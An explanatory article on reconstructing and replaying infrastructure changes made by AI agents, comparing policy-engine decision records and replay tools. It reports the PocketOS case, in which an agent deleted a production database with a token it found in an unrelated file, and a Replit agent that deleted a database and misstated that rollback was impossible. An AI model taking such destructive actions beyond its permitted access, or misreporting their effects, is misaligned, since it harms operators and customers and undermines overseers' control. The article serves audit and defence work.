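# Replay and audit reconstruction of infrastructure changes made by AI

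## Infrastructure changes made by AI and the questions asked afterwards

Replay and audit reconstruction are methods for establishing how an AI agent came to change computing infrastructure and what the change did. An agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, such as a command line or a cloud provider's interface. An infrastructure change alters running systems or their configuration, for example by deleting a storage volume or editing a firewall rule. Engineers have long investigated such changes, but agents make the work harder because they can act faster than a person could review and because the same model may choose differently when given the same task again. Investigators therefore depend on surviving records from the time and on replay, which means rerunning part of the event from those records.

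### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that provides software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. A coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live database its customers relied on. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The database was hosted on Railway, a cloud platform.

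The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave his account on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup where developers test changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, which is a block of persistent storage. To do this, it used an API token, a string of characters that shows a program is authorized to act, which it found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane writes that nobody there knew it could also delete volumes. A single `volumeDelete` request took nine seconds to remove the production volume and its backups, which Railway kept in the same volume. Crane restored the newest backup he could get, which was three months old,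 and spent the Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog. He confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and called `volumeDelete` on a production volume. The request carried valid authentication, and the interface ran the deletion immediately, although the same deletion could be undone for 48 hours if made through Railway's dashboard. He also confirms that the token had account-wide scope, the broadest of four levels. Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited at all. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the token creation screen did not make the choice obvious.

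They also differed, for a while, on whether the data still existed. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, and Crane had understood it that way. But the company also keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite, and Abdelwahab reports, and Crane agrees, that the customer got all its data back. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive as saying that the restoration took thirty minutes once they were in touch, which excludes the more than a day before they made contact.

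Abdelwahab does not identify the backup that Railway used, and nobody has established whether staging and production shared the volume or the agent had the wrong identifier. Abdelwahab's remarks on why the agent acted probably rest on Crane's post, since Railway could see a request arriving at its interface but had no obvious way to see what happened inside Cursor.

Press reports disagree on more than they should:

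- **Data loss.** Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the data of recent months, which matches Crane's first post. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) has the data restored "apparently in full". The later version has both parties behind it.
- **Length of the outage.** Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* gives a 30-hour outage, as does the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Crane's "30+ hours" was the time since the deletion when he wrote, and by then he already had customers running on the old backup.
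- **Authentication.** A legal commentary on Mondaq describes the command as unauthenticated. It carried a valid token.
- **Where the agent was working.** TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* has PocketOS using the agent on live infrastructure; Crane describes a staging task.

Errors are common in records of agent incidents. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, checked 253 such records against the most detailed source they could open for each. They corrected 76, usually for a wrong number, date or model name, and found two records that the sources contradicted.

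### What it did, why the system allowed it, why the agent proposed it

"What happened at PocketOS?" runs together several questions, and an investigator can answer one of them completely while knowing almost nothing about the others.

Effect reconstruction establishes from system records what an action changed. The relevant evidence is in the control plane, meaning the interfaces through which people and programs create, change and delete infrastructure, and in whatever inventory of storage and backups the provider keeps. A log, the running list of events that a system writes as it operates, can prove that a `volumeDelete` request arrived and succeeded, but not that the data are gone for good. Railway's interface made the backups look unavailable while the data were still recoverable. An agent's statements can also be wrong. In July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a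 production database belonging to the software community SaaStr and told its founder that a rollback would not work, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data anyway. Effect reconstruction therefore has to check the underlying records rather than rely on what the interface shows or what the agent says.

At PocketOS, the change was permitted because the token was valid and nothing else on that route blocked it. Organisations that want tighter control can add a policy engine there, which is software that checks a requested action against written rules and returns allow, deny or ask a person. A decision record holds the request, the requester, the rules in force, the facts consulted and the outcome for one such decision.

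A decision record needs a state snapshot beside it, a stored copy of the facts about the system that the decision relied on, because those facts matter as much as the rules. In February 2026 a coding agent working for DataTalks.Club ran `terraform destroy`, a command that removes infrastructure listed in a stored state file. The file was out of date. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) recounts how the command deleted the production database and its automated snapshots. Someone reading only the command could not have seen the mistake, because it lay in the difference between the file and the actual system.

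Reviewers can also make the opposite error and treat an authorised, harmless command as a violation because its log entry looks alarming. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes two agents that issued `DROP TABLE` commands, which delete database tables, against production systems. Both targets were scratch tables that the developer had made shortly before and meant to rebuild, and reviewers judged the commands authorised and harmless. This is a single anonymised anecdote, so it does not show how often such cases occur.

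To explain why the agent proposed the deletion, an investigator needs the trace, which is the ordered record of the run's prompts, model outputs, tool calls and their results. Crane published the final command and the "confession" the agent wrote when he asked for its reasons, but not the run that led up to the command. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), discussing a nine-second database deletion from the same spring, points out that the public account never reconstructed the instructions that could reach the agent. The possibilities include a badly worded task, a misleading error message and text planted in a file, and each requires a different fix.

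*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between event reconstruction and state reconstruction. The first establishes what happened, and the second establishes what the AI system consisted of at the time: the active instructions, the retrieved material, the model and its configuration, the available tools and identities, and the controls that were triggered. The paper argues that ordinary security forensics can miss an AI-caused loss because there may be no break-in to find, only valid credentials and an authorised prompt. This fits the PocketOS case well. The paper's account of that case also shows why state reconstruction needs supporting documents. It says the agent was reportedly instructed not to touch production, but Crane's post mentions safety rules in the project configuration and no such instruction. The discrepancy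 affects the finding because it determines whether the agent broke an explicit prohibition.

### From goal to effect

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the term "decision–action lineage" for an auditable chain that runs from source data to an action and its effect. They insist on distinguishing between a model's output, an agent's decision and the agent's action. For an infrastructure change, the chain can be described in six steps.

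| Step | Record it can leave | PocketOS, from the public accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Task text, standing instructions, who set the task | A routine staging task; Crane does not give its wording |
| Proposal | Trace of the run, including the proposed command | Crane published the command without the run before it |
| Permission check | Decision record and state snapshot | Railway's interface accepted a valid, account-wide token |
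| Approval | Who approved, when, and what they saw | No confirmation step, according to Crane |
| Execution | Log entry with time, identity, parameters and response | Railway confirms an immediate `volumeDelete` |
| Effect | State before and after, backups included | Volume deleted; Railway later restored the data |

An approval record can mislead if it stores only the fact that a person clicked yes. For example, a person might approve a request to "remove the unused staging volume" when the identifier in the request belongs to production. A log that stores only the click will make the deletion look like a human decision. Proposal and execution also need separate entries, because a request can fail, the agent can retry it, or it can time out on the agent's side after the provider has already carried it out.

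Reconstructing a change also requires linking the records, which is difficult when different parties hold them. In the PocketOS case, the company or its tool vendors would hold evidence about the task and the run, and Railway would hold evidence about the token and the request. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's interface treated the call exactly as it would treat one from an automated deployment script. If the log identified the caller only by its token, it would show that the request came from PocketOS's account, but not whether a person, a script or an agent had made it. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* quotes Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point, who wants every agent to have its own account and audit trail. Rose works for a vendor in that market, but his point applies to this case.

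An investigator can use the records to rerun different parts of the process. Policy replay checks a recorded request again against the recorded rules and facts, without running the agent. It tests the permission check but does not show why the agent made the request. Run replay reruns the agent's software with the recorded model outputs and tool results, so the investigator can step through the run without the model generating new outputs.

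In a counterfactual replay, investigators rerun an incident with one condition changed to see whether the outcome changes. Wang and colleagues did something close to this for the Replit incident, working from public reports because they had no access to the company's logs. They built an offline copy in which the software tests used the production database, which the report blamed for the deletion, and a matched copy in which the tests used a temporary database, then had current models work in both. The models wiped production rows in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions without it. This is good evidence that a shared database can lead to such a deletion, but weaker evidence about what happened in the original run in July 2025, which involved a different model and a user's repeated orders to change nothing.

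### Who asks, and what they need

The operator has to get the service running again, so they urgently need to know what the change did. Thirty hours into the incident, Crane still did not know whether any recent copy of his data existed, which was more pressing than the agent's reasons. At DataTalks.Club, the data was restored a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally. In both cases, only the provider could check whether a recoverable copy existed, so even excellent logs kept by the operator would not have been enough.

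Incident responders look for the cause and extent of an incident. They have to ask what else the agent touched, where else its token is stored, and whether another agent is about to do the same thing. How much they have to search depends on what the credential can access. According to Abdelwahab, an account-wide Railway token can reach everything in every workspace its owner belongs to, so responders have to check more than the one volume that vanished.

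An auditor tests whether controls worked over a period and across many actions, including those that ended well. In the scratch-table episode, three developers on the team had switched off approval for individual commands, and their environments held credentials that could reach production. The organisation did not count the two deletions as security incidents, because they were authorised and did no harm, but an auditor would still want to know about the missing approval step. Leung and colleagues suggest that a written policy or a prompt is not a control boundary if the agent can still carry out the forbidden action with its tools and credentials.

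Regulators have to establish whether an organisation met its duties, which depend on the law and the sector. Leung and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires logging and technical documentation for high-risk systems. Whether a given coding agent counts as high-risk is a legal question that cannot be settled from logs. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues report, the Australian government opened an investigation after an OpenAI agent accessed government health portals. Such an inquiry may begin long after the event and depend on records from the company under investigation, so investigators need evidence that the records are complete and unaltered.

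## Why the action was allowed: decision records and policy replay

Policy replay runs a recorded request through the permission check again. The PocketOS check was simple enough to replay by hand because it depended only on the token, and it allowed any request with a valid account-wide token. Most written policies use more than a token, and whether anyone can replay them depends on which records the operator kept.

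### The decision as a function

One can write the decision as

d = f(A, P, S)

where A is the requested action in a standard form, P is the version of the policy in force and S is the state snapshot. The result d is allow, deny or ask a person, and f is the policy engine. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, specifies a policy engine for agents with this formula and requires that two evaluations with identical inputs always agree. Rules and systems remain free to change. The requirement only excludes hidden inputs: if A, P and S are the same and d differs, something else influenced the answer.

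Take an invented case. An agent asks to cut a pool of servers from 12 nodes to 6. Policy v41 lets an agent remove up to half of a pool's nodes if average utilisation, the share of capacity in use, is below 40%, and denies the request otherwise. The snapshot records 12 nodes at 35%. The engine makes two comparisons:

- 12 − 6 = 6 nodes removed, and 6 ≤ 12 ÷ 2
- 35% < 40%

Both conditions hold, so d is allow. The utilisation limit ensures that fewer nodes can handle the work. Twelve nodes at 35% carry about 4.2 nodes' worth, which six nodes can take over with capacity to spare.

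The request contains only the target size, six. The decision depends just as much on the current size, which is part of S. If the pool had grown to 14 nodes, the same request would remove eight of them, more than half, and f would return deny.

The standard form exists because agents phrase the same request in many ways. In one of Fatmi's examples, a sentence asking to deploy the payments service to production and two structured tool calls with differently named fields all become the same A. The form has fields for the actor, the target system, the operation, the resource, its parameters, the likely extent of the impact and the context. Conversion discards the agent's explanation, so A does not record why the agent wanted the change.

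Fatmi also advises that the engine make no network calls while evaluating a request. The surrounding software should gather the facts first and put them into S. Otherwise, a rule that fetches utilisation live will fetch a new figure during replay, and the investigator will be computing a different decision.

### What the record has to contain

The fields of a decision record follow from what a stranger would need to compute f again, plus what an investigator needs to know about the people involved. For the server pool, the record might look like this:

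| Field | Server-pool example |
|---|---|
| Requested action | Set the pool to 6 nodes, in the agent's wording and in standard form |
| Policy | v41, with its full text in storage |
| State | 12 nodes; 35% utilisation; when and where each figure was measured |
| Time of evaluation | Four minutes after the utilisation reading |
| Software | Versions of the policy engine and of the converter to standard form |
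| Outcome | Allow |
| Requester and delegated authority | Scaling agent, acting for the on-call engineer, who let it resize pools but not delete them |
| Human approval | None required |
| Deciding clauses | Half-pool limit: passed. Utilisation limit: passed |

The policy field has to identify the whole set of rules, not only the clauses that applied. A decision to allow an action often depends on a prohibition not applying, and an investigator can confirm that only by evaluating the prohibition too.

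The software versions belong in the record because f is a program. Fatmi's converter uses a table of aliases to treat "billing" and "svc_billing" as the same service. If someone later edits the table, the same raw request can produce a different A. Fatmi notes that the result is stable only while the converter stays unchanged, but the Faramesh record has no field for the converter's version.

An engine can also fail in the middle of a check. Faramesh then denies or holds the request as a precaution. If a timeout rather than the policy caused the denial, a replay with every input available may return allow. Unless the record gives the reason for the denial, the mismatch looks like a faulty engine or an altered log.

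Delegated authority takes more space than a user name. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, treats the requester as a chain, for example an engineer who instructs a planning agent, which instructs an executing agent. Each link has a set of permissions with expiry times. The authority at the end of the chain is the intersection of all the sets, after removing whatever has expired:

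K\* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

Suppose the engineer may read metrics, resize pools and delete pools. The planner received only the first two permissions, and the executor received only permission to resize. Then K\* contains only resizing. Even if the executor obtained permission to delete, the intersection would exclude it because the planner never had it. An investigator can't check this from a record that names only the executor. Because the permissions have expiry times, f also depends on when it is evaluated, which is one reason to store the time of evaluation.

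Human approval is easiest to replay when it is recorded as another fact in S. In Faramesh, a person's approval updates the state, and the engine evaluates the request again rather than releasing the action directly. The record then needs to show who approved, with what authority, and on what information. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, give an insurance example in which both the authority and the information are inadequate. A document parser finds three exceptions to the underwriting guidelines, which an agent condenses into "one material issue". A junior underwriter approves an $8.2 million exposure from that summary, although the rules require a senior underwriter. Their design stores the approver, their claimed authority, the policy version and a fingerprint of the decision record.

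To identify the deciding clauses, Bhadane and colleagues have every applicable rule return a vote. The engine stores all the votes and returns the most restrictive one. The stored votes make a contested decision easy to trace and show which rules would still have blocked the action without the strictest one.

### How the published designs compare

Faramesh's portable record has seven fields: a sequence number, a hash of the action A, an identifier for the policy version, a hash of the snapshot S, the outcome, the time, and the hash of the previous record, which helps to reveal tampering. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. An investigator can use it to confirm that a stored copy of the snapshot is the right one, but cannot recover the snapshot from it. Replay therefore needs the action, the snapshot and the policy text from another store, and Fatmi's appendix describes fetching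 them. An operator who keeps only the seven fields can show that the engine made a decision but cannot recompute it. Fatmi's claim elsewhere in the paper that replay requires no data beyond the record itself is therefore wrong for the record as defined.

Tallam's architecture has one component that decides and four groups of existing controls that carry the decision out, in the network, the identity systems, the machine running the agent and the data stores. Its evidence record contains:

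- the full delegation chain
- the decision
- the policy clauses invoked
- a report from each of the four groups on whether it did its part
- identifiers that link related records
- a signature

This record explains a decision far better than a row of hashes does, but it is less useful for recomputing one. The decision algorithm also reads the session state, which is what the agent has already done in the session, and the record does not list it. For example, one rule that Tallam discusses forbids an agent to send anything outside the company once it has read confidential material. The same request can therefore be allowed before the agent reads the material and refused afterward. To see why, an investigator would have to rebuild the session from earlier records. Tallam writes that the chain, the action and the invoked clauses are enough to reproduce the decision, but the reproducibility claim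 for the algorithm itself includes the whole policy and the session state as inputs.

The engine in the five-plane design can also change a request instead of just allowing or denying it. In the server-pool case, it might reduce the cut so that eight nodes remain. The record would then need both the action the agent requested and the action the engine permitted, or a reader could think the agent had requested the smaller cut.

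*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system called OpenKedge, in which a model proposes changes to cloud infrastructure and a separate component checks and executes them. Each log entry contains the proposed action, the agent's justification, the yes-or-no result, the action executed, a hash of the facts consulted and a hash of the previous entry. The entries have no field for the policy version, so if the rules changed between two entries, the log as defined would not show which rules applied to each.

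OpenKedge evaluates its rules with Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source policy engine that is older than any of these designs. The engine's decision log can store the full input and result of each query, along with the revision label of the policy bundle, which is the package of rules and data the engine had loaded. Some rules call functions whose results vary, such as a web request or the current time. The engine can optionally cache these results and write them to the log for a replay to reuse. A typical log entry therefore comes closer to letting someone recompute the decision than Faramesh's hashes do, provided that the operator archives every bundle. Gaps remain because the publisher chooses the revision label, the label does not cover facts loaded separately from the bundle, and masking a sensitive input also removes it from the replay.

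| Needed for replay or explanation | Fatmi | Tallam | He and Yu | Bhadane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Hash | Not a separate field | Proposed and executed action | Full action |
| Policy | Version identifier | Clauses invoked | Not listed | Versions of all governing rules |
| State | Hash | Session state not listed | Hash | Every value read, and position in the event log |
| Requester | Inside the hashed action | Full delegation chain | Not listed | Actor |
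| Reasons | Not listed | Clauses invoked | Agent's justification | Vote of every applicable rule |

On paper, the design by Bhadane and colleagues is the most complete of the four for recomputing a decision. It also stores the most data, all of which an operator has to protect.

### Replay with a wrong fact

The snapshot for the server pool records 35% utilisation, but the reading is four minutes old. Traffic has risen since, and the true figure at the moment of the decision is 62%. An investigator who has both numbers can run the check twice:

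- f(A, v41, 35%) = allow
- f(A, v41, 62%) = deny

Replaying the recorded snapshot reproduces the original decision, so the engine applied its rules correctly to the inputs it had. Replaying with the true figure shows that the stale reading changed the decision. At 62%, twelve nodes carry about 7.4 nodes' worth of work, more than six can handle. Replaying only the snapshot would not have revealed this error.

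A matching replay shows that the decision followed from its inputs, but not that the inputs were true. To find the true figure, an investigator has to look for a separate source, such as the raw readings in the monitoring system. The deletion at DataTalks.Club also followed from an out-of-date input, in that case a state file rather than a reading.

The two results also help locate the fault. The engine worked, but policy v41 had no limit on the age of a reading, and the monitoring system delivered its data late. The owners of the policy and the monitoring system both have something to fix. Replay can also be used to test a repaired rule against old requests.

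If the log had shown allow but a replay on the recorded snapshot had returned deny, the investigator would instead suspect a bug in the engine, the wrong policy version, an unrecorded input or an altered record. Mismatches are more useful than matches for finding faults in the decision system.

OpenKedge also compares the agent's justification with the observed state. It rejects, for instance, a request to shut down a server for high processor load when the load is 15%. But the scaling agent's request would pass if it justified the cut by pointing to low utilisation, because the justification would match the snapshot, which rests on the same late reading. He and Yu assume that the facts consulted contain everything needed to judge whether an action is correct and safe, an assumption that fails in the server-pool case.

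### Decisions that go stale

A snapshot can also be accurate when the decision is made but wrong by the time the action runs. Bhadane and colleagues, two of whom list addresses at a business called RunCtrl, address this problem in an October 2026 paper. Their main example is an insurance claim. An agent may approve payouts below $5,000 without senior review, and it properly approves one of $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, so the earlier approval no longer justifies paying.

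For every decision, their controller keeps a "decision read set", a list of each fact and rule it used, with the value and version at the time. Any later event that changes an item on the list makes the decision stale, and it stays stale even if the old value comes back. If another revision returned the estimate to $4,800, the claim would still need a new decision. Unrelated events leave the decision in force.

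They separate this from the question of whether someone can reproduce a past decision, and state four assumptions:

- **Interception.** Every registered change passes through the controller, because the agent holds no credentials of its own for making such changes.
- **Event logging.** Every relevant event, including an expiry, enters the log before any later action that depends on it.
- **Preservation.** The log only grows, and nobody alters or loses its entries, the starting state, the stored values or the versions of the rules and replay procedures.
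- **Dispatch.** No new event can enter the log between the final check and the release of the action.

Reproducing a past decision requires only that its inputs and rules be preserved. The investigator rebuilds the state from its starting point and the events up to the recorded log position, then applies the stored rules and gets the same outcome, without the agent or a model. The proof is short, because a deterministic program returns the same result from the same inputs. It contributes a list of what must be preserved. The other assumptions support a stronger claim, that no governed action that is irreversible or binding on outsiders goes out based on a stale decision.

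The rule fits insurance claims better than server pools. A claim's estimate changes a few times, whereas a pool's utilisation may change every few seconds. If the read set contained the exact utilisation figure, every permission to resize a pool would expire almost at once. Bhadane and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their tests, where a valid approval lapsed because an amount had changed within the same limit. An infrastructure operator would probably record whether utilisation was below 40%, and count only a crossing of that threshold as a change. If the policy had a second threshold at 30%, the operator would need to record that too, because, as Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge, a missing dependency lets an outdated approval stand.

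Faramesh instead handles staleness by including the policy version and a hash of the state in its permission to execute. The component that carries out the action rejects the permission if either no longer matches. On that description, if utilisation rose to 62% and fell back to 35%, the hash would match again unless the state also included a timestamp or a counter. Whether this is a defect depends on the action. For a resize, the current figure is probably what matters. But if a person approved the action after reading a file, an intervening change may be a good reason to ask again.

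Neither approach would have caught the server-pool error by itself. The rise to 62% had not reached the snapshot when the engine decided. If it also did not reach the log before the resize went out, a case the logging assumption simply rules out, the decision would still look current.

### Requests that the standard form merges

A replay uses the standard form, A, rather than the agent's original words, so the conversion must keep everything that affects the outcome. Fatmi's rule is that requests with the same effect should get the same standard form, and any change of meaning should produce a different one. The paper's example breaks this rule. Of its three requests to send an email, two differ only in the order of their fields, while the third has a space after the word "ok" in the message body and an additional field with an empty value. All three get the same standard form and hash, although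 the third would send a different message.

A stray space in an infrastructure request can select a different object. Some storage services treat "backup" and "backup" followed by a space as separate files. Suppose an agent asks to delete the second, an accidental copy. If the system executes the standard form, which drops the space, it deletes the real backup. If it executes the original request, it deletes the copy, but the decision record describes deleting the real backup. The empty field could also matter, because in some configuration interfaces sending an empty value removes a setting, while omitting the field leaves it unchanged.

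Faramesh also uses the hash to prevent duplicate execution. When two requests share a hash, the later one receives the decision already made for the earlier one, and by default the system carries out the action only once. If requests with different content share a hash, the system could therefore skip the later one.

The example is a printed trace, and the released software may handle spaces better. A converter could also have separate rules for each tool and keep every character of a file name. Storing the agent's raw request beside the standard form would still be an easy precaution, since it lets an investigator rerun the conversion and see what it dropped.

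### What the tests measured

Fatmi tested Faramesh on a single Apple M1 computer with synthetic requests. In the baseline setting, with 256 policies and a 64-kilobyte state, a complete decision took 2.24 milliseconds at the median and 9.61 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. These times include converting the request, evaluating it and writing the record. Most infrastructure changes take much longer, which suggests that the added delay is no reason to omit decision records, at least at that scale. The tests did not involve a network or several machines sharing one log.

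The determinism test converted 10,000 requests and obtained one hash, which shows that the converter merges variants of the same request, as intended. It does not test whether the converter keeps different requests apart, so a converter that gave every request the same hash would also have passed. Given the email example, the missing test is the more important one. The paper separately reports, without giving a number, that repeated evaluations of identical inputs always agreed.

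Fatmi also tried to bypass the engine. None of 10,000 direct calls to a tool succeeded, nor did any of 50,000 attempts with an outdated policy or state. A million duplicate requests produced no double execution. The paper's coverage figures are hard to reconcile with these results. It defines coverage as the share of execution attempts that either had a valid permission or did not run, and reports 0.9993 in normal operation and 0.9987 with bypass attempts. Taken literally, this means that 7 in every 10,000 attempts ran without permission in normal operation, and 13 in every 10,000 with bypass attempts. The paper attributes the gap to deliberately injected faults and probes, so the figures may count blocked attempts as unauthorized executions. This needs to be clarified before anyone cites the figures as evidence that nothing gets past the engine.

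He and Yu report the largest replay test of the group. They ran 10,000 proposed changes to simulated cloud infrastructure through OpenKedge, 7,500 of them routine and 2,500 unsafe. The system executed the routine changes and blocked the unsafe ones. A script then reconstructed all 7,500 executed actions from the log, with a match rate of 100%.

If the 7,500 cases were independent samples, finding no mismatches would put the true mismatch rate below about 0.04% with 95% confidence. That is a reasonably good bound on random faults such as corrupted entries, but the test could still miss systematic faults, because 7,500 easy cases can all fail to trigger the same fault.

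Every replayed action was benign and had originally been allowed, so a replay program that approved everything would have made no mistakes on this set. The set excludes the 2,500 blocked requests, where the rules had the most effect. An investigator may well need to reproduce a denial, for example when an agent failed to restart a service during an outage.

The comparison also covered the executed action, which is already a field in the log entry, so a script could score 100% by reading that field back. He and Yu write that the result indicates that the facts behind each decision survived in the log. By their definition, the entry contains only a hash of those facts, so the script must have found them elsewhere or done without them. The test is decent evidence that the log was intact and readable, but much weaker evidence that someone could use it a year later to work out again why each action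 was allowed.

Tallam's reference implementation covers only the core of the policy engine. In a thousand synthetic workflows, Tallam removed some of the evidence records and estimated from the rest what the agent could have done. The estimate never omitted an action that had taken place. By the paper's definition, the estimate should also narrow as records are added, but the paper reports that it "never shrinks". This is the opposite property, and the wording doesn't make clear which of the two the test confirmed.

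Bhadane and colleagues wrote 42 cases by hand, 27 with failures and 15 without, and replayed each three times in every configuration. The decision records were byte-identical. The tests used no live agent or outside system, so the result shows only that the program is deterministic on these cases.

The same cases tested the rule for stale decisions. The controller identified all 15 approvals that later events had invalidated, held 14 of the actions before release, and arranged compensation for the one already released. The comparison system could not have identified any, because its authors designed it never to recheck an approval. They acknowledge this and add that an engine that simply re-evaluated the policy just before release could catch many of the same changes.

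Requests sent to a person rose from 5 to 14 out of 43, and the controller unnecessarily held one of the 15 clean cases. In five additional cases full of irrelevant events, a version that reacted to every change made 74 new evaluations, while the version that tracked only relevant facts made none. But the relevant facts had been marked by hand, which would be much harder to do for a real cloud environment.

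### When replay fails

The policy version used for the original decision may no longer exist. If v41 is gone and only v42 remains, replay shows what today's rules would do. The same problem is harder to notice when someone edits a threshold in an emergency without changing the version number, because "v41" then refers to two different sets of rules. Storing a hash of the policy text in each record reveals the edit, and archiving the text makes the replay possible. Investigators also need to know which version applied to the request. Bhadane and colleagues describe a rule change that leaves a case covered by neither the old version nor the new one. Their controller pauses such a request because there is no determinate policy to evaluate.

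Missing snapshots are harder to replace because the state of a running system is not archived the way a policy can be. An investigator may try to rebuild S from monitoring data, but monitoring systems commonly average old readings to save space, and the investigator cannot confirm a reading of 35% from an hourly average of 48%. A stored hash helps if the snapshot was tiny. If every other field is known and utilisation is a whole-number percentage, the investigator can hash all 101 possible snapshots and find the one that matches. This is not feasible for a 64-kilobyte snapshot with many unknown values.

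Some actions never go through the policy engine. The PocketOS agent used a token it found in an unrelated file, and this could happen even at a company with an excellent policy engine in front of the agent's regular tools. The decision log would then have no record of the deletion, and an investigator couldn't tell from it whether the agent had made no request or had bypassed the engine. He and Yu try to prevent this by giving only the component that checks requests the credentials to change infrastructure. Fatmi requires every tool to reject a request without a valid permission. Both measures work only if the operator finds every route, including old scripts, administrator consoles and forgotten tokens. Bhadane and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover changes made outside the registered routes. To find such changes, an investigator has to look in the cloud provider's log for changes with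 no matching entry in the decision log.

Conversely, a decision may be recorded but not enforced. Faramesh has a shadow mode that evaluates requests and records the results without enforcing them, so that operators can try out a policy. An action with a "deny" record from that mode may still have gone ahead, and the seven fields do not show which mode was active.

Rules that call an AI model can also produce a different decision on replay. Suppose policy v41 also had a model rate how risky each change looked, and denied anything above 0.30. The model rated the server-pool request 0.28. On replay it may return 0.33, because model outputs can vary between runs or because the provider has since updated the model. The request would then be denied, even though the rules and facts had not changed. Bhadane and colleagues avoid this by banning hidden model calls from the decision. A model may still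 assess the request beforehand, but its rating is logged, and the engine only compares the logged value with a fixed threshold. Replay then uses 0.28 and returns the original decision.

Fatmi similarly lets policies consult a risk estimate, and argues that this preserves determinism because the estimator works on the standard form and a fixed snapshot. That holds only if the estimator is also fixed, or if the record includes its output. He and Yu's check of the agent's justification raises the same concern. They call the check deterministic but do not explain how it converts free text into something it can compare with measurements. If a model does the conversion, the log would also need to include the model's output.

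Recording the rating makes the decision reproducible but does not make the rating more accurate. If the model underestimated the danger of the cut, every replay will still use its 0.28, just as it will use the recorded utilisation figure of 35%.

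## Re-running the agent from a recording

Policy replay starts from the agent's request. Run replay also covers the steps that led to the request, because it reruns the agent's software on the recorded answers from the model and tools.

### Recording and replaying a run

Suppose the scaling agent that cut the server pool had been running under a recorder. agentrr's *Deterministic record-and-replay debugger for AI agent runs* describes a tool that captures model calls, tool calls, clock readings and random numbers. For the server pool, such a recording might contain five entries:

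| Step | What the agent's code asks for | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The current time | 14:02:10 |
| 2 | The size and utilisation of the pool | 12 nodes, 35% |
| 3 | The model's next action, given the task, the time and the figures | Set the pool to 6 nodes |
| 4 | A random number to label the request | 48213 |
| 5 | A resize to 6 nodes, labelled 48213 | Accepted |

To replay the run, the investigator starts the agent's original code with network access blocked. Each time the code makes a request, the recorder intercepts it, computes a key from it and looks up the response stored under that key. If there is one, the recorder returns it and the code continues as it did the first time. If there is none, the replay stops and reports the unmatched request.

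The replay doesn't resize any real pool, because at step 5 the code receives "accepted" from the recording and the request never reaches the live system. The investigator can pause at any step, inspect the software's variables and start over as often as needed.

The first mismatch often appears some steps after its cause. If the recorder had failed to capture the time in step 1, the code would put the current time into the prompt, and the replay would stop at step 3 because nothing in the recording matches that prompt. The investigator would then have to trace the mismatch back to the unrecorded time. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system with a strict replay mode that catches this error and a permissive mode that lets it pass.

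### agrepl

*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, a command-line tool that records an agent through a proxy between the agent and the network. The proxy forwards each request and stores it with the response. According to its README, a developer records a run with `agrepl record -- python agent.py` and replays it with a command such as `agrepl run run-010`. The developer does not have to change the agent's code, and the agent can be written in any language. During replay, agrepl blocks all outbound traffic and answers requests from the stored trace.

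The lookup uses a matching function, K(s), to compute each request's key, which determines which requests count as the same. If the key for step 5 covered only the web address of the server pool, a request for 6 nodes and a request for 8 would both receive the stored "accepted". If it covered every byte, a new random label would be enough to stop the replay. When the tool compares two runs, it similarly sorts differences in HTTP headers, the technical details sent with each web message, into signal and noise. A changed date header, for example, rarely matters.

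Mudasiru ran 250 replays over five workloads and reports a replay fidelity of 1.0 and a 98.3% reduction in median time per step. The README describes replay as "a lookup, not a re-execution", which explains both figures. The agent's code runs again, but it reads every outside answer from storage, which is much faster than waiting for a model. A fidelity of 1.0 therefore means that the replay matched the recording. It does not show that the model would give the same answers again or that the infrastructure would end up in the same condition, because the replay involved neither the model nor the infrastructure.

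The number of workloads matters more than the number of replays. Replaying one recording 50 times shows that the lookup is stable, but more replays won't reveal a problem that none of the five programs triggers. Mudasiru developed the tool and ran the tests.

A proxy can record only what crosses the network. The README describes capturing HTTP and HTTPS traffic, but a program normally gets the time, random numbers and local files from its own machine. This could matter in a case like the DataTalks.Club deletion, which followed from an out-of-date state file. If the agent's tools read such a file from the local disk, the proxy would not store it. If someone then corrected the file and replayed the run, the agent would get different information, and the replay would probably stop at a request that the original agent never made.

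### Matching by order or by content

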